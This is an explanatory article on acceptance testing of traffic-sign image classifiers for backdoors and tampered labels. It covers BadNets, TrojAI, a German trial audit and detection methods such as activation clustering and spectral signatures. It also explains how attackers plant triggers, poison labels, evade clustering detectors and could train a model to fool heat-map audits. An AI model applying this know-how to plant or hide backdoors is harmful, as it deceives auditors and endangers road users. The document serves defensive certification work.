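# Testing image classifiers for backdoors and tampered training labels before vehicle certification

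## What a backdoor is and what an acceptance test must decide

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. In a car, the pictures come from a camera and the classes might be types of traffic sign. Developers train a modern classifier on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect pictures, attach a label to each one (the name of its correct class) and run an algorithm that adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program's answers match the labels. Anyone who can change the pictures or the labels can therefore change what the finished program does.

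A backdoor is behaviour that somebody deliberately trains into a model and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a sticker, an object in the scene or a change to the whole image, such as a sepia tint. When the trigger is present, the model outputs a wrong class, known as the target class. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research program TrojAI, calls a backdoor a trojan.

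Before a vehicle is approved, an independent body called a certifier examines its systems and decides whether they meet the requirements. The practical question is whether the certifier can find a backdoor before the car goes on the road. This requires an acceptance test, which is a pass/fail test that the certifier applies to the finished model before approving it.

### How a changed label becomes a backdoor

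Written as mathematics, a classifier is a function $F_\Theta$ with weights $\Theta$. It turns an image $x$ into a list of probabilities, one per class, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. The training set consists of images $x_i$ with labels $z_i$, and training looks for weights that make the sum

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far an answer lies from its label. False labels enter this sum on the same terms as true ones. If the training set holds many ordinary stop signs with the label "stop", and also some stop signs with a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit", then the weights with the smallest sum are weights that respond to the sticker.

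Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built backdoored image classifiers in *BadNets*. In their scenario, a buyer sends a network design and training data to an outside trainer, who returns the weights. The buyer does not fully trust the trainer, so she measures the model's accuracy on images she kept to herself and accepts it only if the accuracy reaches a target, $a^*$. The trainer can do anything he likes as long as the model meets this target.

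Their data were 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the training images, pasted a picture the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each sign, and changed the label of the altered stop signs to "speed limit". Then they trained a standard network of the time on the original and altered images together. They did this with three triggers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), training a separate network for each.

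| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that the trigger can work as a physical object as well as when it is digitally pasted into an image.

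The last column of the table is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. This rate depends on which inputs are counted. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) excludes images that already belong to the target class, which is sensible because the attacker gains nothing when the model reads a speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues counted only stop signs. Some triggers work on one source class and have no effect on the others, and TrojAI planted many of this kind. If a system has 43 equally common classes and a trigger only turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, its success rate is 100% over stop signs but about 2.4% over all images outside the target class, so a tester who looked only at the second figure could miss the backdoor.

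### Why a clean test set does not reveal it

The buyer's rule in the BadNets scenario is an acceptance test that a backdoored model can pass. Her images contain no trigger, so they test only the behaviour that the attacker left intact. On such images, the network with the flower backdoor scored slightly higher than the clean one.

The third column of the table shows that all three tampered networks were worse at plain speed-limit signs, the bomb network by 12 points, though this was mostly hidden in the overall average. A requirement of 80% accuracy in every class would have failed the bomb network and passed the other two. With only one network per trigger, some of the gap may be due to chance in training. Checking accuracy class by class takes little effort and is worth doing, but an attacker who expects the check can retrain the network until its accuracy in each class looks normal.

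A bigger test set does not help much either. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, point out in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that natural images are very unlikely to contain the trigger. Testing every possible image is infeasible because, by their count, a common network that takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible inputs.

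A tester could still put stickers on test signs and hope to hit on the right one. Here the BadNets data carry a warning. When Gu and colleagues showed the honest network signs with the yellow square, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, although nobody had tampered with it. A sticker gets in the way of recognition for ordinary reasons too, so a drop under a sticker proves nothing by itself. (A second tampered network, trained to give a random wrong answer whenever it saw the square, fell to 1.3%. That one would be hard to miss, if the tester happened to pick a yellow square.)

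Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a developer who starts from a downloaded model would. Its accuracy on clean Swedish images was 74.9%, against 72.7% for a network derived from a backdoor-free model. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's fell only to 70.2%.

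### Label errors, adversarial examples and backdoors

Two other faults look enough like a backdoor to confuse a tester.

Wrong labels can make a model unreliable without creating a backdoor. Large image sets contain mistakes, and Berghoff and colleagues cite work that puts the share of wrong labels as high as 30% in some. Enough wrong labels, whether accidental or introduced just to spoil the model, make it inaccurate on ordinary images, and an ordinary accuracy test can detect that. Errors confined to a single class are harder to detect this way. If half the stop signs in the training data are mislabeled, the model may misread stop signs in general, yet in a test set with 43 equally common classes, even a total failure on stop signs lowers overall accuracy by only 2.3 points. This failure doesn't depend on a trigger, so a class-by-class accuracy check will find it.

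The other is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker alters after training so that the model misclassifies it. The attacker takes an untampered model, computes which small changes to the input push the output towards another class, and applies them. The model has these weak spots because training covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Some adversarial patterns work on many images, and some work as printed stickers on real signs, though Berghoff and colleagues note that the physical kind takes much more effort.

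An adversarial sticker and a backdoor sticker can have the same effect on the road. An attacker finds an adversarial pattern by searching for one that happens to work, whereas he chooses a backdoor pattern himself and trains the model to respond to it. The backdoor is more convenient for him because he can pick something inconspicuous. The two are hard for a tester to tell apart because a finished model comes with no record of how the pattern came to work. Reese and colleagues write that the two behave very similarly, and that a detector which finds a patch with a strong effect on the output may have found either. Other researchers have blurred the distinction further by using adversarial patterns as triggers.

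False alarms were a major problem in TrojAI for years. Many of them turned out to be ordinary misclassification, where the detector had found a class that the model was bad at. The evaluation team, led by the US standards institute NIST, responded by training its test models to be as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, so that a planted trigger would stand out. A certifier can't do this because it must test the models that manufacturers submit. Natural backdoors, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model picks up from untampered data, are even harder to distinguish from planted backdoors than ordinary misclassification is.

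Unlike an accuracy test, an acceptance test for backdoors has to infer from a classifier's present behaviour or weights whether somebody planted one.

### Who could tamper, and what the certifier gets to see

The outside trainer described in BadNets is only one possible attacker. A data supplier can alter both images and labels before the developer sees them. Someone with no formal role as a supplier can also tamper with the data. Reese and colleagues describe how large public image sets are sometimes spread over many web servers, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and serve doctored pictures to everyone who downloads the set. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) mention an attacker who puts stickers on real stop signs and waits for camera cars to photograph them.

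A labelling contractor may be unable to edit the images but can still plant a backdoor by choosing a trigger that already appears in them. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that relabel a small share of the images containing, say, a red car. A model vendor controls the whole training run, and can also insert a backdoor into an existing model by retraining it on special data, without the original training set. An insider at the manufacturer may be able to do any of these things with a valid password. Reese and colleagues cite press reports alleging that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training there.

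Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently being found in the wild, and that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack when run on models from public repositories. The case for testing rests on what an attack could do and how many parties handle the data, rather than on a record of incidents.

The tests a certifier can run depend on what the manufacturer hands over. Researchers classify this access in slightly different ways. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) separates defenders who can look inside the model from those who can only query it, and defenders who can inspect the training data from those who have only the model. Three levels of access cover most certification cases.

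A certifier who has only the model can run weight analysis, which computes statistics of the weights in each layer and checks whether they resemble those of a tampered model. This needs no images, but it needs other models for comparison, including clean reference models, which the certifier knows to have no planted backdoor. She can also compare the network's design with the published one, which Reese and colleagues consider a fairly easy check and which would expose a backdoor built into the architecture. If the manufacturer grants only query access, so that she can submit images and read the model's answers but not inspect the model itself, she can do neither check.

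With **the model and a few clean images**, the certifier can watch how the model classifies real signs and how its answers shift when she changes them. This is the usual setting for trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that makes the model assign images of other classes to a given class. Abad and colleagues call a trusted set of clean images a standard assumption in the literature. Because that trust matters, a certifier would do well to take her own photographs.

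With **the full training set**, the tester can compare labels with pictures, look for images that the network treats as exceptions to their class, or train a second model from scratch. This is the only level of access at which she might find the tampering itself and not just its result. However, some attacks, called clean-label attacks, leave every label correct and work through the images alone, so checking the labels finds nothing. The audit also depends on assurance that the vendor really used these data, because a dishonest vendor can hand over an untampered set instead.

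TrojAI focused on the finished model because organisations that buy models often cannot see the training data. Most published defences also act after training. Abad and colleagues put the share at nearly 60%, with 33% acting during training and less than 5% either acting before it or hybrid. They think this neglects the stages where defence works better. A certifier that can legally demand the training data would be in a stronger position than the defender assumed in most of this research.

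### The two error rates

At any of these levels the test ends in a verdict on one model, and there are four ways it can turn out.

| | Test flags the model | Test passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has a planted backdoor** | Correct detection | Missed backdoor |
| **Model is clean** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The detection rate, from the top row, is the share of backdoored models that the test flags. The false-alarm rate, from the bottom row, is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. If a trial uses 50 backdoored and 50 clean models, and the test flags 45 of the backdoored models and 5 of the clean ones, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Because both rates are calculated over models, measuring them requires training many networks and recording which ones are backdoored. This was much of NIST's work for TrojAI. Over the whole program, the evaluation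 team produced 19,264 models for its test rounds, about half of them with trojans.

Most detectors give each model a score, and the tester flags every model above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also rejects more clean models, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Research papers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). TrojAI eventually adopted it as its main measure because the earlier one penalized detectors for badly calibrated probabilities even when they ranked the models well. ROC-AUC is fair for a research contest, but a certifier has to fix one threshold in advance, and two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can perform quite differently at a fixed threshold.

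Many papers report similar-looking detection and false-alarm rates for runtime filters, programs that sit in front of a model in operation and check each incoming image for a trigger. STRIP, a well-known filter, blends the incoming image with others and checks how much the model's answer varies, on the theory that a trigger will keep forcing the same answer. A filter can be useful in a car, although Berghoff and colleagues note that a fully self-driving car, by definition, cannot pass a suspicious image to a human for a second look. But a filter's error rates are measured over images, so they do not carry over to an acceptance test.

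Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean images, and a certifier uses it as an acceptance test by running 100 clean images through it and rejecting the model if any are flagged. If the errors are independent, a clean model passes with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A false-alarm rate of 1% per image therefore produces a false-alarm rate of about 63% per model.

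## A German trial audit of a traffic-sign classifier

In 2022 three German organisations explored how to audit a neural network in a car. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) commissioned the project, AIMobilityAuditPrep. Its partners were ZF, a large supplier of car parts, and TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜViT), a test house for IT security. Together they wrote a catalogue of requirements, trained a traffic-sign classifier and published its results on three of the requirements, of which it passed two and failed one.

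None of the three tests checks for a backdoor. The trial is still relevant because it produced a pass or fail verdict on an actual network, and a backdoor test would have to fit into an audit of this kind. According to BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), there were not yet suitable standards, methods and requirements for the AI-specific risks in cars. The main vehicle rules then, such as ISO 26262 for functional safety and UN Regulation 155 for cyber security, dealt with conventional software.

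### Fifty requirements, graded by risk

The partners compiled 50 generic requirements by selecting the parts of existing safety and security standards that would matter for a neural network and rewording them. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, lists the subjects as performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. Some requirements apply to the whole vehicle system and others only to its AI component.

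Each requirement has a grade for every automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), the ISO 26262 risk scale that runs from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). A system's level depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how well they can control it and how badly it could injure them. At each level a requirement is "highly recommended", "recommended" or "not recommended", and the manufacturer needs to implement those that are highly recommended. An auditor who knows a system's level can look up which requirements to check.

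The checks are either metric-based or evidence-based. In a metric-based procedure, the auditor runs the model on data and compares a measured value with a limit. Using a detector to score a network for hidden triggers would be an example. In an evidence-based procedure, the auditor reads documents, source code and data and judges whether they meet the requirement. This would include reviewing who could edit the training labels.

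Either way, the auditor first chooses and justifies the parameters, then describes the procedure, and then gives a verdict. The first step matters a lot. For example, the catalogue requires only that performance stay within "the allowed worst-case error", so somebody has to decide for each system what the worst case is and how much error to allow.

### The audited system

The partners considered ten uses of AI in cars and rated each for safety relevance, complexity, ease of attack, required resources and how well the results would apply to other uses. They shortlisted lane keeping, detection of other road users and a traffic-sign assistant. The sign assistant had the lowest safety relevance of the three because it only displays signs to the driver. The partners chose it anyway because it was simple and needed few resources, which let them test more requirements. They assumed it might count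 as ASIL A if the car also used the signs to regulate its speed.

The trial was therefore at the low end of the risk scale. This makes little difference to the three published requirements, which are "highly recommended" at all four risk levels.

In a real car, one network finds the signs in the camera picture and a second one classifies the cropped signs. The partners built only the classifier. They took ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that researchers often use as a baseline, and trained it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public image set with 43 classes of sign. They added no artificially altered copies of the images. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023), a BSI slide presentation of the results, reports an accuracy above 99% on ordinary images.

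| Requirement | What the auditors specified | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: performance within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 images correct (78.7%) | Fail |
| 7, alternative version | Accuracy above 90% under an adversarial attack | 552 of 2,580 images correct (21.4%) | Fail |
| 30: independent training, test and evaluation data | Nothing to specify | Three disjoint sets, split before training | Pass |
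| 33: explained decisions | The decision depends on the sign's figure, colour or shape | Heat maps of 60 images per class point to the centre of the image | Pass |

(The results slides number the last two requirements 14 and 32.)

The partners trained their network on the standard GTSRB images and did not report running the tests on a deliberately tampered network. The claims about backdoored models in the next three sub-sections are therefore inferred from the design of the tests, not from the trial's results.

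### Rain and adversarial noise

For the rain test, the auditors used software that draws rain over clear images. They chose the 90% limit as an example, because heavy rain is common in Germany and they considered the assistant still reliable enough at that accuracy. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that a real audit would need experts to justify the limit and check whether the simulated drops are realistic. With 2,580 images, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, so chance does not explain the 11-point shortfall. The strength of the simulated rain might explain it, since lighter rain would presumably have reduced accuracy less.

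A backdoored network would do about as well in the rain as the same network without its backdoor, since the test images show water but no sticker. If the developer adds rainy pictures to the training data, the network may well meet the 90% limit with its backdoor intact. The backdoor would cause the network to fail only if its trigger looked like rain, because many of the test images would then activate it and accuracy would fall sharply.

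In the alternative version, the auditors replaced the rain with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to produce adversarial examples. PGD starts from a test image $x$ with the correct label $z$ and repeats one step many times:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_t), z)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ shows which way to move each colour value to make the network's answer worse. The program moves every value a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction. If the image then differs from the original by more than a limit $\varepsilon$, the operation $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings it back within that limit. The auditors set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3. If this has its usual meaning, each colour value could move by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough for a person to see the noise.

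This kind of attack is closer to a backdoor test than rain is, because it searches for inputs that mislead the network. But it searches for a different change to each image and counts any wrong answer as a success, so the accuracy figure does not show whether one pattern causes many images to be assigned to one class. An auditor could learn more from the same run by tabulating which wrong classes the network predicted. A class that received most of the errors would be worth investigating, but it would not prove tampering, because errors can also concentrate in one class in an untampered network.

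The budget also limits what PGD can reveal about backdoors. PGD spreads limited changes over the whole image, while a Post-it completely replaces a small area. A vendor could train a network to resist PGD at the chosen budget and still leave in a backdoor whose trigger needs a larger change. A low score under PGD isn't evidence of a backdoor either, since the project's own network fell to 21% without any deliberate tampering. Alagarswamy and colleagues add that PGD works on digital images, while attacks on the real sign are the larger threat and more important to test.

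Requirement 7 could still accommodate a proper backdoor test. Its worst case can include security threats as well as bad weather, so a certifier could require, for example, 90% accuracy under any sticker that covers up to a tenth of the sign. Checking this would require a search for the most damaging sticker, which is close to what trigger inversion does. The certifier would also need a threshold that a clean network can meet. 90% may be too strict, because the clean BadNets network fell below it when the signs had a plain yellow square on them.

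### Independent data splits

Developers divide their images into a training set, from which the network learns, and separate sets on which they evaluate it. If the same picture appears in both the training set and an evaluation set, the network can score well by remembering it. Requirement 30 is meant to prevent this. Alagarswamy and colleagues add that different pictures can also be too similar, so frames from one video of one scene should not be split between sets.

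The auditors checked the documentation, the code and the contents of the data sets. They found that the developers had split the data into three disjoint sets before training, and they judged that all three had the same distribution of images.

Tampered data can easily meet this requirement. Suppose a labelling contractor puts a false label on 500 stickered signs in a collection of 50,000 images, and the developer then splits the collection at random 80:10:10. About 400 of the tampered images land in the training set and about 50 in each of the other two. The three sets are still disjoint and have the same mix, so they pass.

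The 50 tampered images in the test set carry the false label. A network that has learned the trigger gives that label, so the developer's software counts its answers as correct. A network that ignored the sticker and recognised the sign would be marked wrong on all 50 images and lose one percentage point of accuracy on a test set of 5,000. A developer who compares two candidate networks on this set could choose the backdoored one for its higher score.

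An attacker might instead tamper with the training set after the split. Only the training set would then contain stickered signs, so its distribution would differ slightly from the others. An auditor would notice only if she compared the sets for the right feature, and 500 images are 1.25% of a training set of 40,000. According to the slides, the datasets "appear" independent and from the same distribution, which suggests an inspection rather than a statistical test sensitive enough to detect the difference.

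An auditor needs the training data and the code that splits them to check requirement 30, and that access also helps her look for backdoors. She could examine the labels, for example. She could also ask for a fingerprint of the data files (a short code that changes if anyone alters a file) and have the developer repeat the training on those files, which would make it harder for the developer to pass off a substitute dataset.

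### Heat maps as evidence

Requirement 33 is based on an ISO 26262 recommendation that engineers compare a system's design with the finished product. A neural network has no such design, because nobody wrote down how it should recognise a stop sign. The partners therefore asked for an explanation of the network's decisions that the auditor can compare with what a sign reader ought to look at.

They used Grad-CAM, a method that colours an image according to how much each region contributed to the answer. Image classifiers such as ResNet-18 process a picture in layers, and each of the later layers produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps. A feature map records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $y^c$ the network's score for class $c$. Grad-CAM first works out how strongly each map affects the score, by averaging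 the gradient over all $Z$ positions:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the maps with these weights and keeps only the positive part, which speaks for class $c$:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Software enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture and lays it on top, with red for the highest values.

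The auditors drew 60 random images from each class, 2,580 in all, and looked at the heat maps. The red areas lay in the centre of the image, where the sign is, so the auditors passed the network without setting a numerical limit. Alagarswamy and colleagues suggest that a real audit could automatically measure how much the background contributes. They rate the testability of this requirement as medium and that of the other two as high.

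On a picture without a trigger, a backdoored network relies on the sign itself, as a clean network does, so its heat maps should look the same and it should pass. The outcome could differ only if some of the 60 pictures contained the trigger. If an auditor samples from tampered training data and 1% of the pictures in a class carry the trigger, the probability of drawing at least one is $1-0.99^{60}$, or about 45%. At 5%, it rises to about 95%. An auditor who drew one would see a stop sign labelled "speed limit" and could notice the error without a heat map.

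Even on a triggered picture, the stated rule may not be strict enough. A Post-it on the face of the sign lies where the auditor expects to see red, and a coarse heat map may not separate it from the letters next to it. The rule also accepts decisions that depend on the sign's colour, which could include the yellow of the Post-it. Heat maps are more likely to expose triggers in the background, because the red area would then lie outside the sign.

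BSI has since become wary of such methods. In 2025 it published a whitepaper on explainable AI "in an adversarial context". On its overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, it describes the secure and reliable use of these methods in assessment procedures as questionable, but it still considers them useful for research and for improving models. The distinction makes sense for backdoors. A developer looking for his own mistakes has no reason to deceive himself. A dishonest vendor, however, controls the weights from which the auditor calculates the heat map, and could in principle add a term to the training loss that penalises heat anywhere except on the sign.

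### Poisoned data and the other requirements

BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* illustrates this kind of attack with a diagram in which an attacker adds images of traffic signs with a yellow Post-it and a false label to the training data. BSI notes that such manipulation is hard to detect in testing and considers it more likely when developers use data or pre-trained models from outside sources.

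Alagarswamy and colleagues also mention data poisoning, which means tampering with training data, but only in their survey of known threats. They do not connect it with a requirement or a test. They print only three of the 50 requirements, so it is unclear from the paper whether any of the other 47 deals with poisoned data. Von Twickel's slides list several other test methods that the partners took from ISO 26262. None of them is specific to backdoors, though some could help if an auditor adapted them.

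One method is error guessing, in which testers use their experience to guess likely faults and test for them. A tester who knows the literature would put yellow squares on stop signs, and would catch an attacker who had copied a published example. Another is fault injection, in which testers introduce a fault on purpose and observe how the system responds. An auditor could add a few hundred falsely labelled signs to a copy of the training data and see whether the manufacturer's own checks find them. A third method runs a design model and the finished code on the same inputs and compares the outputs. It misses the backdoor if both contain it or if no input contains the trigger.

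The partners built their test software in modules so that others could add requirements and use cases. A simple addition would be to run the same tests on a second ResNet-18, trained on GTSRB images with a planted trigger. This would replace the reasoning above with measurements, though it would not yet provide error rates. A network of this size takes little compute to train.

### What came after the trial

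The follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, again brought together BSI, ZF and TÜViT. The trade site B2B Cyber Security gave September 2024 as its end date. According to von Twickel, the project was meant to examine more complex systems, including industrial-grade ones, try out other requirements and test how well current countermeasures work. These countermeasures could include defences against backdoors, but he does not specify them in his slides. The project was also meant to produce a technical guideline for homologation, the official approval of a vehicle type. BSI had wanted such a guideline from the start, and eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* mentions that the guideline could contribute to international standards at the United Nations.

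In January 2025, BSI took its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles in Geneva. It was one of two BSI documents on the agenda under artificial intelligence in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*. Its timing and subject match the plans for AIMobilityAudit. Judging by its title, the guideline describes how to derive requirements for a given system rather than setting one fixed list with limits. Under such a process, a certifier would test for backdoors only if the people analysing the system identified tampered training data as a threat and chose a test for it.

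In July 2026 BSI published a draft with a much wider scope, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), and asked for comments by 31 August. The security consultancy usd describes the draft in *A5* (2026). The first published criteria form a basic module for AI of any type and purpose. The audit method follows C5, BSI's scheme for cloud services, and builds on the international auditing standard ISAE 3000. In such audits, the auditor mostly checks whether an organisation has suitable controls and uses them, so A5 resembles the evidence-based half of the 2022 trial more than the metric-based half. A general module can require a company to control who changes its training data, but a limit for hidden triggers in image classifiers would need its own module.

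BSI has also drafted a catalogue of 143 metrics and methods for training data quality. The ones described in heise online's *Data quality* concern how well the data represent reality, such as whether they cover rare situations or over-represent some groups. Changing the labels of 500 signs among 50,000 would hardly affect these metrics. To find those signs, an auditor has to compare individual images with their labels.

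## Auditing the training data and its labels

A false label is easier to find in the training data than in the finished network, because a person can look at a mislabelled picture of a stop sign and see the error. When the developer hands over the training set, the certifier can trace where the images came from, check whether anyone has altered the files and have people relabel some of the images. She can also search the whole set statistically for images that the network handles differently from the rest of their class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes such searches as a dominant defence before training.

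### Provenance records and file hashes

A provenance record lists who took each image, who labelled it and who later changed the image or its label. Berghoff and colleagues consider this documentation mandatory because developers need it to trace a fault to its source. They also recommend examining any automatic labelling software and the reliability of human labellers. The record mainly helps a certifier decide which images to check most closely, since images that the developer took and labelled in-house were handled by fewer people than images from a public download.

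A labelling contractor can send a hash (a fingerprint of the file) with the labels. If the developer's copy later gives a different hash, somebody has changed the labels. The publisher of an image set can also list a hash next to each image's web address, so that developers can detect pictures replaced by attackers who buy expired domains.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as when somebody computed the hash. If the contractor added false labels before that, every later comparison will still succeed. Berghoff and colleagues similarly point out that secure transmission from a trusted supplier doesn't prove that the data were correct to begin with. So the certifier also has to look at the images.

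### Relabelling a random sample

In blind relabelling, people who cannot see the existing labels assign new ones to a random sample of images, and the certifier compares the two sets. She should draw the sample herself, after the developer has given her the hashes. Otherwise he could correct the sampled images first.

Suppose somebody has tampered with a share $p$ of the labels. One random check misses the tampering with probability $1-p$, and $n$ checks all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one tampered label, she needs

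$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Share of labels tampered | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The lower rows matter because an attacker may not need many images. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tampered with 0.3% of the images in a handwritten-digit dataset with very uneven class sizes, and their backdoor succeeded more than 95% of the time. An auditor would need to check about 1,000 images to find one that had been tampered with.

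The required number of checks hardly depends on whether the collection holds a hundred thousand images or ten million. At five seconds per image, one person can do 3,000 checks in a little over four hours. GTSRB has 39,209 training images, according to *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Relabelling all of them would take about 54 hours, so the certifier could skip sampling for a set of this size.

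Accidental labeling errors make the audit harder to interpret. If 1% of the labels are wrong by accident and 0.1% are tampered, 3,000 checks will find about 30 accidental errors and 3 tampered labels. The certifier should compare the mislabeled images for a repeated object or a repeated wrong class, because nearly every real data set would fail a rule that allowed no wrong labels. She needs at least two tampered images to see a repetition, and 3,000 checks give her only about an 80% chance of finding them. A 95% chance requires about 4,750 checks.

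Once an auditor has found a few tampered images, she can use them to look for more. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) compare every remaining image with a small set that an expert has confirmed as clean or tampered. Even a handful of confirmed tampered images helped considerably. They tested the method on pictures of everyday objects and only against clean-label attacks, so its value for finding mislabelled traffic signs is unknown.

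### Activation clustering

Statistical methods cover the whole collection, and many of them use the network's activations, the values that its internal units output for an image. A backdoored network may label both a real speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign "speed limit". But it responds to the printed number in one case, and to the sticker and the features of a stop sign in the other. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used this difference as follows:

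1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations in the last layer before the answer.
3. Group the images by class, and compress each image's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its images and repeats.
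5. Decide whether one of the clusters consists of tampered images.

The last step, deciding whether a cluster contains tampered images, is the hardest because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three methods. The first compares the clusters' sizes, since tampered images should be a minority. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the clusters are separated. The third trains a new network without one of the clusters, then uses it to classify the images left out. The cluster is suspicious if the network assigns more of these images to some other class than to their own label.

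The tests used US traffic signs in five classes, with Post-it-like triggers on stop signs. When tampered images made up 15% or 33% of a class, clustering separated them perfectly from the clean ones. The rules for deciding whether a class had been tampered with were less reliable. The warning-sign class had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without tampering, so the score could not reveal it. Cluster size would not have worked either, because the tampered images formed a cluster of 29%, while one clean class of handwritten digits had split 30 to 70. Only retraining worked every time, and for GTSRB it could require training up to 43 extra networks.

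A certifier can avoid much of this by looking at the clusters. Chen and colleagues printed one as a mosaic of small pictures, and it plainly showed that stop signs with Post-its on them had been labeled "speed limit". With 43 classes and two clusters per class, there are 86 mosaics to look through, which takes an afternoon.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of splitting the class in two. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations for image $x_i$ and $\hat R$ their average over all images with the same label. The method finds the direction $v$ in which the class varies most (the top singular vector of the centred activations) and computes

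$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

If a class contains a group of tampered images, the difference between that group and the rest should account for much of the variation. The tampered images then lie far out along $v$ and score high. The user assumes an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the tampered share, removes the highest-scoring fraction $1.5\varepsilon$ of the images in each class, and trains again.

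Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as birds and cars, with 5,000 training images per class. When they added 500 tampered images to a class, the method left at most 7 of them in the data. When they added 250, it left as many as 57. Even then, retraining removed almost all of the backdoor. The retrained network assigned the attacker's chosen label to 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data.

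They also proved a condition under which the method works. If $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average activations of the clean and tampered images, and $\sigma^2$ limits how much either group varies in any direction, it is enough that

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the actual tampered share. At 5% the averages have to be about $11\sigma$ apart, and at 0.5% about $35\sigma$. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, but the guarantee becomes harder to meet as the number of tampered images falls.

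### Results on German traffic signs

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) tested both methods and a newer one, confusion training, on GTSRB. Confusion training keeps training the network on the suspect data while also training it on a few trusted images with random wrong labels that change at every step. This prevents the network from learning what ordinary signs look like, but it still responds to the trigger, so the images whose assigned labels it still predicts are suspected of being poisoned.

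Each cell gives the share of tampered images caught, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Data | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | – / 39.1% | – / 7.1% | – / 3.3% |
| BadNets trigger | 98.0% / 38.3% | 97.0% / 7.1% | 100% / 0% |
| WaNet (trigger differs between images) | 54.0% / 49.7% | 0% / 3.3% | 99.6% / 0.6% |
| Adap-Patch (designed to evade clustering) | 64.7% / 25.4% | 0% / 4.1% | 94.2% / 2.6% |

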